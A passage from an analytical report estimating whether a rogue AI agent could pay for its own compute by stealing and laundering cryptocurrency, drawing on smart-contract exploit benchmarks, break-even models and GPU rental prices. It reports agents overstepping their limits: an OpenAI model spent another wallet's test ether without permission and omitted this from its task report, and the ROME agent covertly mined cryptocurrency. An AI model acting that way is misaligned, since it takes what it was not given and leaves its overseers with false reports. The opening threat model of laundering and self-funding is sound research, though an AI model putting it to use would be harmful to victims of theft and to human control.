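A rogue agent could probably contact these launderers, since they deal with strangers online and have little reason to ask who a customer is. They might never find out that the customer was an AI. The agent would also be offering the discounted cryptocurrency they want.

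The larger problem would be finding a launderer the agent could trust. North Korean groups bring launderers hundreds of millions of dollars every year, so a launderer who cheated them would lose a valuable customer and might fear reprisals. An unknown agent with $100,000 offers little future business and cannot threaten anyone in person. A guarantee service could reduce the risk of being cheated, but the agent would then have to trust the service. The agent might also test a launderer with small amounts first, which would protect most of its money but take longer.

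Launderers' customers often want cash or money in a bank account, neither of which would be much use to an agent. The agent would need the launderer to pay it in cleaner cryptocurrency or to pay its bills directly. If the launderer paid its bills, the agent would depend every month on a criminal who could raise the price or stop paying. If a computer provider accepted cryptocurrency without looking closely at where it came from, the agent could do without a launderer and avoid the commission.

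## What can AI agents steal by themselves in tests?

In tests, AI agents have repeated past thefts from smart contracts, taking a simulated total of more than half a billion dollars. When researchers gave two agents almost 3,000 contracts with no known flaws, the agents found two flaws, worth a total of $3,694. Nearly all of this research concerns smart contracts, because researchers can copy a blockchain onto a private computer, let an agent attack the copy and count what it steals, without risking anyone's money.

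### Repeating past thefts

SCONE-bench is a test that scores agents by how much money they steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues published it in late 2025 while working in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two similar blockchains. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection that reproduces past attacks as runnable code.

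For each case, the software copies the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. The agent receives the contract's source code, details such as its balances, and a starting fund of one million units of the blockchain's own currency (ether on Ethereum). It then has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that profits from it. The attack counts as a success if it increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units. The agent must sell any other tokens it takes for the blockchain's own currency, so the score reflects the price it gets for them.

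Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. But many of the real thefts from these contracts had been public knowledge for years, so the models may have read about them in training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at thefts that happened after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts and took at most $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, the best single model, had a later cutoff. It exploited 13 of the 20 contracts with thefts after that date and took $3.7 million.

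Two flaws account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 yielded about $370,000 in total, or roughly $22,000 each. A single success made up an even larger share of Opus 4.5's total, $3.5 million of $3.7 million, and the other twelve averaged about $17,000. These averages are well below CertiK's median of about $104,000 for thefts in 2025, although the two lists cover different kinds of theft.

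GPT-5 exploited the same $3.5 million flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it was less thorough in attacking the other contracts that shared the flaw. Xiao and colleagues use this case to argue for counting dollars instead of successes, since an attacker cares about the money. They estimate that the amount stolen in simulation doubled every 1.3 months over a year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. But two flaws account for almost all of the final sum, so that rate may largely reflect when models first managed to exploit those two. The share of contracts exploited rose from 2% to 56% in the same year, which is better evidence that the models' skill improved broadly.

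Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025, based on the number of exploits in their sample rather than the money stolen. Hacken's figures imply that thieves took about $520 million through contract flaws that year, so the $4.6 million is less than 1% of the total. The sample is too small to show what share the agents would have missed, but it contains no evidence that they could have taken a large part of the year's money.

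Among 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025, the correlation between several measures of code complexity and the amount stolen was close to zero. The amount depended instead on how much money the contract held. An agent with modest skills could therefore steal a large sum through an easy flaw, but it would have to find one in a contract that held a lot of money before anybody else did, and those contracts presumably attract the most scrutiny.

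### Searching contracts with no known flaws

The second part of the study is closer to what a self-funding agent would have to do. Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts that developers deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that had public source code and issued a standard type of token that had been traded in September and had at least $1,000 available on decentralised exchanges. On 3 October, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined all of these contracts once, again in simulation.

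Both agents found two zero-days, flaws that nobody had publicly reported. The resulting exploits were worth $3,694, and GPT-5's model fees for the whole search came to $3,476. In the terms of the earlier formula, the chance of success *p* was about 1 in 1,425, the average gross theft *G* was $1,847 and the cost of an attempt *a* was $1.22. The expected gain was

*pG* − *a* ≈ $1.30 − $1.22 = $0.08 per contract,

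or $218 for the whole search, before any losses from laundering. If GPT-5 had missed either flaw, it would have lost money. With only two successes, the true rate could easily be high enough for a comfortable profit or low enough for a steady loss.

The larger flaw let outsiders credit themselves with extra tokens. Exploiting it would have yielded about $2,500 on the day of the search and nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. The researchers wrote to the developers and got no reply. While they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group, an anonymous outsider removed the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

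The other flaw, in a service for launching new tokens, let outsiders collect fees that belonged to someone else. The researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agents discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

Xiao and colleagues expect such searches to become cheaper. Most of the $3,476 went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker with better filters could skip many of them. Models are also becoming more efficient. Over four generations of Claude, the median amount of text models processed per successful exploit fell by about 70%. But the $3,694 was everything these models found in six months of new tokens on one blockchain, and searching the same contracts again with the same model would probably add little. Gervais and Zhou, who built a similar system, have modelled the break-even point in more detail.

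The search also left out older contracts, other blockchains and code that developers hadn't published, and many of the tokens it covered had little money behind them. A more specialised system, *EvoPoC* (2026), found 16 zero-days in five real projects, whose developers have since confirmed or patched them. This is stronger evidence that AI systems can discover new flaws than two successes among 2,849 small contracts, but weaker evidence about income, because a developer may confirm a flaw that would have brought a thief very little.

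### Finding a flaw and profiting from it

An agent that finds a flaw still has to turn it into money, and several tests from 2026 examine these two skills separately.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERCHAINBENCH*, built a larger test from the DeFiHackLabs collection, with 541 past incidents on nine blockchains. For the 200 cases in the exploit test, they told the agent what type of flaw the contract had and which function contained it. The agent then had 30 minutes to write an attack, could check its attempts as it went, and kept its best result. Its score for each case was

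min(agent's profit / real thief's profit, 1).

GPT-5.5 did best, taking an average of 43.7% of the money per case. This differs from the share of contracts it exploited, because an agent could average 50% by taking half of the money in every case or all of it in half of the cases. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in total, and its model fees averaged $2.39 a case, or about $480 for all 200 cases.

The older GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, 43.3%, but took only $25.3 million. A few large thefts evidently account for most of the difference in money taken, so the $57.4 million total measures ability less reliably than the 43.7% score.

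DeepSeek V4 Pro's result may matter most for a rogue agent, because it is an open-weight model that no company could withdraw. It scored 36.6% and took $44.7 million, at a cost of $0.37 per case. Other open-weight models did much worse, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 3.6%. Still, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one was smaller in this test than their prices might suggest.

In a separate test, the agents had to find the flaw in a contract themselves. The best score was 37.5%, counting only answers that named both the type of flaw and the exact function. If finding and exploiting a flaw were independent, an agent with the best score on each would take about 16% of the available money without hints. The real figure is probably higher, because flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to exploit.

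EVMbench, which OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests similar skills on 120 flaws from 40 security audits. In one part of the test, agents attack contracts on a local blockchain while software checks whether balances have changed (Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in this part (The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*). GPT-5, released about six months earlier, exploited 31.9% (The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*).

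EVMbench concluded that the main obstacle was finding a flaw, not exploiting it. With hints, one agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7%. However, these results can't easily be converted into an estimate of income. Huang and colleagues point out that the local blockchain starts blank, with no copy of real balances. Auditors had found the flaws, many of which might never have earned a thief anything.

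The models may also have seen the answers in training. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, noted that most of the audits were public before the models' training data ended, in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Those dates also weaken Huang and colleagues' evidence that models don't depend on having seen the answers. They found that exploit scores fell only slightly on recent thefts (from 44.9% to 38.8% for Opus 4.7), although scores for finding the flaw fell by 12 to 16 points. But they counted every theft since January 2025 as too recent for any of their models to have read about, and two of those models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, have training data that ended months later.

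In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) avoided this problem by collecting 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. They first repeated EVMbench's exploit tasks with 15 combinations of model, scaffolding and settings. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, well below its original 72%, so the scores seem to depend considerably on the test setup.

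On the 22 new thefts, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade. But when five agents each had six hours to exploit each contract, none made a profit in any of the 110 attempts. They spent most of the time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after a few failed transactions, and others couldn't put together the series of loans, permissions and trades the attack required.

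The 110 attempts involved only 22 contracts, so they provide less evidence than 110 independent attempts would. If we count each contract once, zero successes out of 22 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. An agent with a much lower rate than that could still make a profit if attempts were cheap and successful thefts were large. Peng did the work as an intern at BlockSec, a blockchain security company where Zhou works, and such companies benefit if human auditors remain necessary.

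The venture investor a16z crypto found a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes its test of an agent built on GPT-5.4, using 20 past thefts that involved price manipulation, in which an attacker briefly distorts a price that a contract relies on. The agent was given the contract to attack and the general kind of flaw it had. A profit of more than $100 counted as a success.

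At first the agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. The researchers then found that it had been looking up the real thief's transaction on a public record of the blockchain and copying the method. When they blocked access to later records, it succeeded in only 2. They then gave it guidance based on the same 20 thefts, and it succeeded in 14.

The agent in a16z crypto's test found its answers through a blockchain-record service, and other tests could share this weakness. Huang and colleagues blocked most internet access but let their agents fetch source code from such services. If the agents had any way to look up later transactions, copying could have inflated the 43.7%.

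Even when the agent failed, it identified the main flaw, but it often calculated that an attack wouldn't be profitable and stopped. In one case it had the right strategy but rejected it because it underestimated the profit. When the researchers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. A rogue agent with the same habit would pass up thefts it could carry out.

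| Test | Help the agent received | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, thefts after cutoff | Source code, balances, huge starting fund, eight attempts | 13 of 20 exploited by one model |
| CyberChainBench | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the original profit, on average |
| EVMbench tasks, rerun by Peng and colleagues | Source code, local blockchain | Score of 61.1% |
| New thefts, Peng and colleagues | No hints | 0 of 110 attempts |
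| Price manipulation, a16z crypto | General kind of flaw | 2 of 20 |
| The same cases with guidance | Methods drawn from the same thefts | 14 of 20 |

Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts in SCONE-bench, while newer models exploited none of 22 in a test by Peng and colleagues. Different amounts of help probably explain much of this gap. SCONE-bench gave agents background information, almost unlimited money and eight attempts, while Peng and colleagues required them to collect the information and obtain the tokens themselves. The test environment may also have contributed, since nearly every agent recognised the flaw in six of the 22 new thefts, all fairly simple, yet oddly none could profit from any of them.

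### Why simulated dollars overstate income

In most of these tests, the agents don't have to find out which contracts are vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a profit from SCONE-bench because every contract in it is known to be vulnerable. In CyberChainBench, where the agents also knew where to look, GPT-5.5 took about $120,000 for every dollar of model fees. GPT-5 took $1.06 per dollar when it had to search contracts with no known flaws. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of contract, but the cost of searching is probably the main reason for the gap.

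The simulated totals also consist of money that someone else has already stolen, so no agent starting today could collect it. To have taken the $4.6 million in reality, the agents would have had to examine the right contracts at the right time and act before the thieves did. The $550.1 million covers thefts spread over about six years.

The starting fund of one million ether is also unrealistic. At an illustrative price of $3,000 per ether, it would be worth $3 billion, and an agent with that much money wouldn't need to steal. The size of the fund matters less for attacks that take a single transaction, because a thief can often use a flash loan, a very large loan taken out and repaid within that transaction. Attacks that need capital for longer can't rely on flash loans. A real agent would also need some cryptocurrency of its own to pay transaction fees.

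In a simulation, nobody else is trying to take the money or protect it. Outsiders reached both of the flaws in the zero-day search, one to rescue the funds and the other to steal them. Competition has probably increased since then. HackenProof, a bug-bounty platform, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Reports to Immunefi, a rival platform, rose by 136% in the first nine months of the year compared with a year earlier. Many of the extra reports are invalid or duplicates, but they show that many people are already using AI to look for flaws in the same kinds of code.

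Letting agents retry distorts the results less seriously, because a real thief can also rehearse an attack on a private copy of the blockchain at little cost beyond computing. The main difference is that balances and prices on the real blockchain keep changing during the rehearsal, and a defender may fix the flaw.

### Why the tests may understate it

SCONE-bench leaves out the most lucrative kind of theft. Xiao and colleagues removed cases that involved stolen private keys or tricking people, because their agent could not attempt them. By Hacken's count, access-control failures, which include stolen keys, cost victims about four times as much as contract flaws in 2025. The other tests also focus on contract code, and none of them measures how much an agent could steal by breaking into a company's computers or deceiving its staff.

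Even for contracts, the tests cover only some kinds of attack. Nearly all the cases in CyberChainBench fit within a single transaction, so it barely tests slower attacks that take hours or days. The time limits are also short, at an hour for SCONE-bench and half an hour for CyberChainBench, while a rogue agent could spend weeks on a contract that held enough money. Six hours per contract didn't help the agents that Peng and colleagues tested, but a stronger model could benefit more from extra time.

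The published results also lag behind the newest models. The zero-day search used models from 2025, and Peng and colleagues used none released after 19 February 2026. Anthropic later ran Claude Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench and found that it outperformed every other model evaluated. Mythos Preview may not be far ahead of the models in CyberChainBench, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 scores similarly on a range of cyber benchmarks.

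No developer appears to have published a smart-contract score for a model released since September 2026. The nearest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that Astra, the company's September model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages (V8). Attacking a browser and attacking a lending contract both require an agent to understand unfamiliar code and build a working exploit. But a contract attack may also depend on judging prices, loans and the money available, which a16z crypto's agent often got wrong. The 0-in-110 result is therefore weak evidence about what Astra could do, but a perfect score on browser flaws doesn't establish that it could cover its costs by attacking contracts.

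## Is AI already changing real thefts, and would the income last?

People very probably steal cryptocurrency with AI's help already, although investigators can seldom prove it for a particular theft. OpenAI has reported one agent that spent somebody else's cryptocurrency without being told to, but the coins were practically worthless. None of these reports describes an agent that stole to pay for its own computers. An agent that tried would have to compete with everyone else using AI to look for the same security flaws.

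### People stealing with AI's help

The best-known thefts in which AI may have played a part are those from Drift and KelpDAO in April 2026, which brought the thieves almost $600 million. The tracing company TRM Labs thinks North Korean hackers used AI to choose the targets and design the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst at TRM, infers this from how much more inventive the thefts were than earlier North Korean ones. At Drift, the thieves created a token and faked its trading record so that Drift's software would accept it as collateral. After the KelpDAO theft, they pledged most of the stolen tokens to Aave, the largest DeFi lending service, and borrowed against them.

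None of this is direct evidence of AI. Public ledgers record where the stolen money went, but not whether the thieves used AI. More than half a dozen security researchers told Bloomberg that they infer its use from an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target would have been to find. A group that had improved with practice or recruited better people would leave the same signs. The researchers also pointed to the sudden rise in the number of thefts, but that argument is circular if AI is then used to explain the rise.

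The company that runs a model can sometimes see how attackers use it. In November 2025, Anthropic said attackers had manipulated Claude in an attempt to break into about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had succeeded in a few cases. That is stronger evidence of AI use than a judgement about style, though it doesn't concern cryptocurrency in particular. A thief running an open-weight model on private machines would leave no such record with a provider.

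The monthly number of thefts fits the idea that AI has made stealing cheaper. PeckShield counted between 15 and 20 a month from January to March 2026, around 40 a month from April to June, and a record 50 in August. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, which cites these figures, argues that AI can have this effect without carrying out a whole attack alone. If it makes each stage cheaper, attackers can profit from attacking projects that were previously too small to be worth it.

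One of zkSecurity's examples is the first two known attacks on live zero-knowledge circuits, programs that let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such code had some accidental protection because few attackers could understand it. Both projects had made a setup mistake that, according to zkSecurity, a very simple prompt can detect. Friendly hackers used the flaw in one project to rescue about $1.5 million, while the attack on the other took only 5 ether.

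zkSecurity sells an AI auditing tool, so it benefits if projects worry about AI-assisted attacks. The rise could also have other causes, such as higher cryptocurrency prices, which make small balances more worth stealing. AI probably contributed, but the counts can't show how much. They also say little about an agent working alone, because a human thief who uses AI can still choose the target, supply the starting money and arrange the laundering.

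### Agents acting without instructions

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype trading app. Its task included getting the app's code to run on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Publishing a smart contract there requires a fee in test ether, which has little real-world value. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from one it found.

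*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services. When that failed, it checked 362 addresses linked to public recovery phrases, sets of words that can unlock an account. It found an address with enough test ether to pay the fees and used those funds.

In its reasoning log, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was "acceptable" because the phrase was public and the tokens had no value, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). Its final report said the task was complete but did not mention the borrowed wallet. OpenAI discovered the spending three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

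Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the agent hid what it had done. The agent may have left this out deliberately, but it may also have considered it unimportant, and it had set out its reasoning in the log. OpenAI had assigned the task and could inspect the records, so the agent was not rogue in the sense of being outside anyone's control.

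The incident is almost no evidence of whether AI agents can steal valuable cryptocurrency, because the recovery phrases were public. It is better evidence of what an agent may be willing to do. When the model lacked tokens for a task, it took someone else's without asking. OpenAI warns in its report that a model may judge an action harmless and treat that judgment as a substitute for the owner's consent. But the model justified taking the tokens partly on the grounds that they were worthless, so the incident doesn't establish that it would have spent real ether.

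A second incident involved computing power instead of a wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent model called ROME, says the agent diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining during training. Miners do computing work for a blockchain in return for coins. The developers had not asked for this, and the agent's tasks did not require it.

The first sign was a burst of alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall about traffic from the training servers. The team initially suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with the agent's logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one case, the agent had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall.

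The logs show the agent starting the relevant actions, which makes an ordinary break-in less likely, but they don't establish why it did so. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, and reports no plan by the agent to pay its own costs. It also doesn't report how much cryptocurrency the agent mined or who would have received it.

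Mining cryptocurrency would be a poor source of income for an agent that had to rent its GPUs. If mining reliably earned more than the rent, other people would rent GPUs to do the same until the profit disappeared. Mining is much more attractive on hardware that somebody else pays for, but then the owner has a reason to stop it.

ROME and OpenAI's model both ran on computers that their developers provided, so neither had bills to pay, and their behaviour isn't evidence of self-funding, even on a small scale. No case of self-funding has been reported, though one could have gone unnoticed because a blockchain address doesn't show whether its holder is a person. Nobody can yet use real cases to estimate how long an agent could fund itself through theft.

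### When searching for flaws pays

An AI agent that funded itself by stealing from smart contracts would have to keep finding new flaws before others did. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) calculate when such a search would be profitable, based on their own system, A1. A1 gives a language model six tools for studying a contract and testing attacks on a private copy of the blockchain. If an attack fails, A1 returns the results to the model, which can try up to five times.

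Six models made 432 runs on 36 past thefts, at a total cost of about $335. At least one model succeeded in 26 of the cases. These were known thefts, so the cost per success doesn't include the much larger expense of searching through safe contracts.

To estimate that expense, Gervais and Zhou imagine one attacker and one defender who both use A1 to scan every new contract. Each scan costs *c*, and a share *ρ* of contracts contain a flaw worth *V* to a thief. The two are equally good, so each finds a given flaw first half the time. The attacker then takes all of *V*, while the defender reports the flaw and receives a bounty worth a fraction *b* of it. Their average profits per scan are

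attacker: *ρV*/2 − *c*

defender: *ρbV*/2 − *c*.

Setting each profit to zero gives a break-even value of 2*c*/*ρ* for the attacker and 2*c*/(*bρ*) for the defender. With a cost of $3 per scan and a bounty of 10%, the results are:

| Share of contracts with a flaw | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | $60,000 | $600,000 |
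| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | $600,000 | $6 million |

The gap between attackers and defenders could widen if both reinvest what they earn. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for only 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers could dominate unless bounties rise or scanning becomes much cheaper for defenders.

The $6,000 break-even value is too low for a thief who can't spend everything they steal. If the thief keeps a share *k* after freezing and laundering losses, the break-even value becomes 2*c*/(*kρ*). With *k* at 0.5, it doubles to $12,000. The defender doesn't have to launder the bounty, so the attacker's advantage also falls from tenfold to fivefold.

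Gervais and Zhou also assume that the scanner never misses a flaw. If each side independently found half of the flaws, the attacker would find 37.5% of them first, and the break-even value (ignoring laundering) would rise to $8,000. If each side found one in ten, it would be about $32,000. They also leave out the costs of computers, electricity and human checking.

More rivals would also raise the break-even value of a flaw. With *m* equally good searchers, each wins 1/*m* of the races, so a thief breaks even when a flaw is worth *mc*/*ρ*. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, ten searchers would break even if each flaw were worth $30,000. If each flaw were worth $100,000, searching would remain profitable until there were about 33 searchers. A profitable method of finding flaws is therefore likely to become less profitable as others copy it.

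The zero-day search by Xiao and colleagues found two flaws, or about 0.07% of the contracts searched, which is roughly in line with the 0.1% rate that Gervais and Zhou assumed. One equal rival would have halved GPT-5's expected income, turning its $218 profit into a loss of about $1,600.

Gervais and Zhou's figures for defenders are too pessimistic in one respect. The figures are for a bounty hunter, who earns a tenth of the money at risk, whereas a project's owner could protect all of it. The owner can also scan the code before releasing it, when no attacker is racing to exploit it. If a scan costs $3 and 0.1% of contracts have a flaw, scanning would be worthwhile for an owner whose contract will hold more than $3,000, half the attacker's break-even value. Gervais and Zhou suggest offering A1 directly to project owners.

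However, a scan may cost the owner much more than $3. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) notes that an attacker needs only one profitable flaw, while defenders must manually check everything a scanner reports. If that checking cost $300 per contract (an invented figure), the owner's break-even value would be about $300,000. Projects holding less might reasonably skip the scan, which would make small contracts the natural targets for an agent.

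### Is the money running out?

Excluding the Binance theft, losses through October 2026 were about 5% lower than a year earlier, even though the number of incidents rose from 120 to 325. Frances describes this as more attacks with smaller hauls, but the comparison is uneven because it leaves out the largest theft of 2026 and keeps the largest of 2025, the Bybit theft.

Leaving out the four largest thefts in each period changes the result. The total from the remaining thefts nearly doubled, from about $700 million in 2025 to $1.38 billion in 2026, although the average theft fell by about 30%, from roughly $6.1 million to $4.3 million. These figures show no sign that thieves were running out of things to steal. But if the number of thieves grew as fast as the number of thefts, each thief earned less on average.

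An agent's income could still fall once thieves had used up the backlog of old flaws. Gervais and Zhou found that about half of the robbed contracts whose dates they could reconstruct had been vulnerable for more than 24 days before the attack. When many people scan continuously, such flaws should disappear sooner, because either someone steals the money or the developer fixes the code. Thieves would then depend more on mistakes in new contracts.

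Better models can replenish the supply of exploitable flaws by finding ones that earlier models missed. zkSecurity considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. But an agent would benefit only if it had a better model than its rivals or used a new one sooner. Human thieves could take the money first, because they can subscribe to new commercial models, while an agent running on its own copy of an open-weight model would have to wait for a better one to be released.

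Depositors frightened by a theft can withdraw money faster than thieves can steal it. After the KelpDAO thieves used Aave to borrow against their stolen tokens, investors withdrew about $9 billion from Aave in two days, roughly 30 times the amount stolen. The panic spread to platforms unconnected to the theft. A thief who exploits a flaw in a contract can take only what the contract holds, so large withdrawals reduce how much any remaining flaws are worth to thieves. The effect may be temporary if people put the money back or move it to other contracts.

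Defenders can also limit the damage without finding every flaw. Some in the industry want more circuit breakers, which pause or restrict transactions above a certain size. The trading service Jupiter already uses a similar system. Such limits would reduce very large thefts the most, but an agent stealing only a modest sum might stay below them.

Carlsen told Bloomberg that any attempt to stop North Korean hackers armed with AI is ultimately doomed, and that the only solution is to hack them and take the money back. But the losses don't show that all of DeFi is now unsafe. Excluding the Binance theft, losses through October came to less than 2% of the roughly $130 billion investors had in DeFi in May 2026, and some of the largest thefts were from exchanges rather than DeFi.

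That average hides large differences between projects. Small or abandoned contracts may be very unsafe, while a large service can pay for repeated audits and constant monitoring. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, agents failed to profit from any of 22 recently robbed contracts, which suggests that even a real flaw isn't always easy money. zkSecurity, which expects attacks to keep getting cheaper, calls the situation "a change in ROI, not some magic AI apocalypse". (ROI means return on investment.)

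The size of DeFi also limits how far the trend in simulated theft could continue. If real takings started at the $4.6 million from the tests that Anthropic published and kept doubling every 1.3 months, they would exceed DeFi's entire $130 billion in about 19 months.

A single agent could cover its costs with a tiny part of that money if it kept finding flaws before others did. A growing population would have more trouble, because copies of the same model would tend to find the same flaws. Unless they divided up the search, each new copy would raise costs without adding much income.

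## What does it cost to keep one copy running?

At late-2026 prices, an AI agent that rented its own server to run a leading open-weight model would pay about $20,000 a month. If it instead bought the model's output from a company that serves many customers, its total bill might be closer to $1,000 a month. A small model could run for less than $200 a month. The monthly cost *c* in the runway formula therefore depends more on which model the agent uses, and whether it rents a server or buys output, than on the exact rent of a chip.

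### The price of a GPU-hour

Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour. The three Nvidia chips that matter most here are the H100, which came out in 2022; the H200, which has more memory; and the B200, which is newer and faster.

Rental prices vary even for one type of chip. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour across 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An index of actual transactions was 22% lower, at $2.74. IntuitionLabs, which checked providers' price lists on 10 October, found that Runpod and Lambda charged $3.99, while Amazon's cloud service, AWS, charged $6.88 to customers who made no commitment. S&P Global Energy, which has started publishing daily GPU prices, says that rents vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract.

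| Price per GPU-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of posted prices, August | $3.38 | $4.47 | $6.22 |
| Ornn, 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Nebius list price from 1 October | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 |
| Latest reading, late 2026 | $3.53 | $6.53 | $9.52 |

The August medians come via the computing marketplace Akash Network from AIMultiple, a research company that collects prices from 69 providers. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports the September prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, raised its prices for these three chips by 17% to 20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The last row mixes different measures, so it shows roughly what each chip rented for but not how much its rent had changed.

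GPU rents rose steeply during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year, although chips normally lose value as they age. The H100's rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in just the month before 7 September.

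The direction of prices was less clear by November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that Ornn's B200 price fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and that one executive had seen rents on multi-year contracts fall by 30% to 40% within weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200 price rose again in the week to 28 November, to $9.52.

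SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its price for smaller groups of Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. According to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, Elon Musk, who runs the company, said rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large, well-connected clusters. He has large clusters to rent out, so his claim about rising prices deserves some caution. If he is right, an agent looking for eight GPUs would be in the cheaper part of the market.

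An agent could pay less by accepting worse terms. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. But an agent that paid in advance could lose the money if the provider closed its account. It could instead rent interruptible GPUs, which the provider can take back whenever it needs them, but it would have to save its work often and be ready to move.

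Rental prices also vary by location. In September, an eight-GPU H100 server in China's Yangtze River Delta rented for an average of 81,500 yuan a month, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*. At an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $11,600, or $2 per GPU-hour.

Even an agent that can pay may not find a GPU to rent. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had some were refusing to give it up. An agent that lost its server during such a shortage might have to wait for another, even if a provider would accept it as a customer.

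### How much memory a model needs

A GPU can run a model quickly only if the model's weights are in the GPU's own memory. The amount of memory required is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Each parameter takes up one byte when stored at 8 bits, or half a byte at 4 bits. Storing the numbers less precisely saves memory but can make the model slightly worse. Working memory holds the text the model is currently processing, in a form that saves the model from reprocessing it all for each new word.

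Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 1,050 GB at 8 bits or 525 GB at 4 bits. Models of this size usually run on a node, a server with eight data-centre GPUs. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, an H200 has 141 GB and a B200 has 192 GB, so the three kinds of node compare as follows:

| Node | Total memory | Left over at 8 bits | Left over at 4 bits |
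|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | 640 GB | does not fit | 115 GB |
| 8 × H200 | 1,128 GB | 78 GB | 603 GB |
| 8 × B200 | 1,536 GB | 486 GB | 1,011 GB |

The 4-bit version fits on one node of eight H100s. The 8-bit version would need two nodes, which would double the rent. Four B200s could also hold the 4-bit version, with 243 GB of memory to spare. At Nebius' list prices, four B200s cost $34 an hour and eight H100s cost $36, so the newer B200s may be the better deal even though each one costs nearly twice as much.

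Many very large models use only a small part of their weights for each word they produce. This makes them faster but doesn't much reduce the memory they need, because the next word may require a different part.

### The yearly rent of a node

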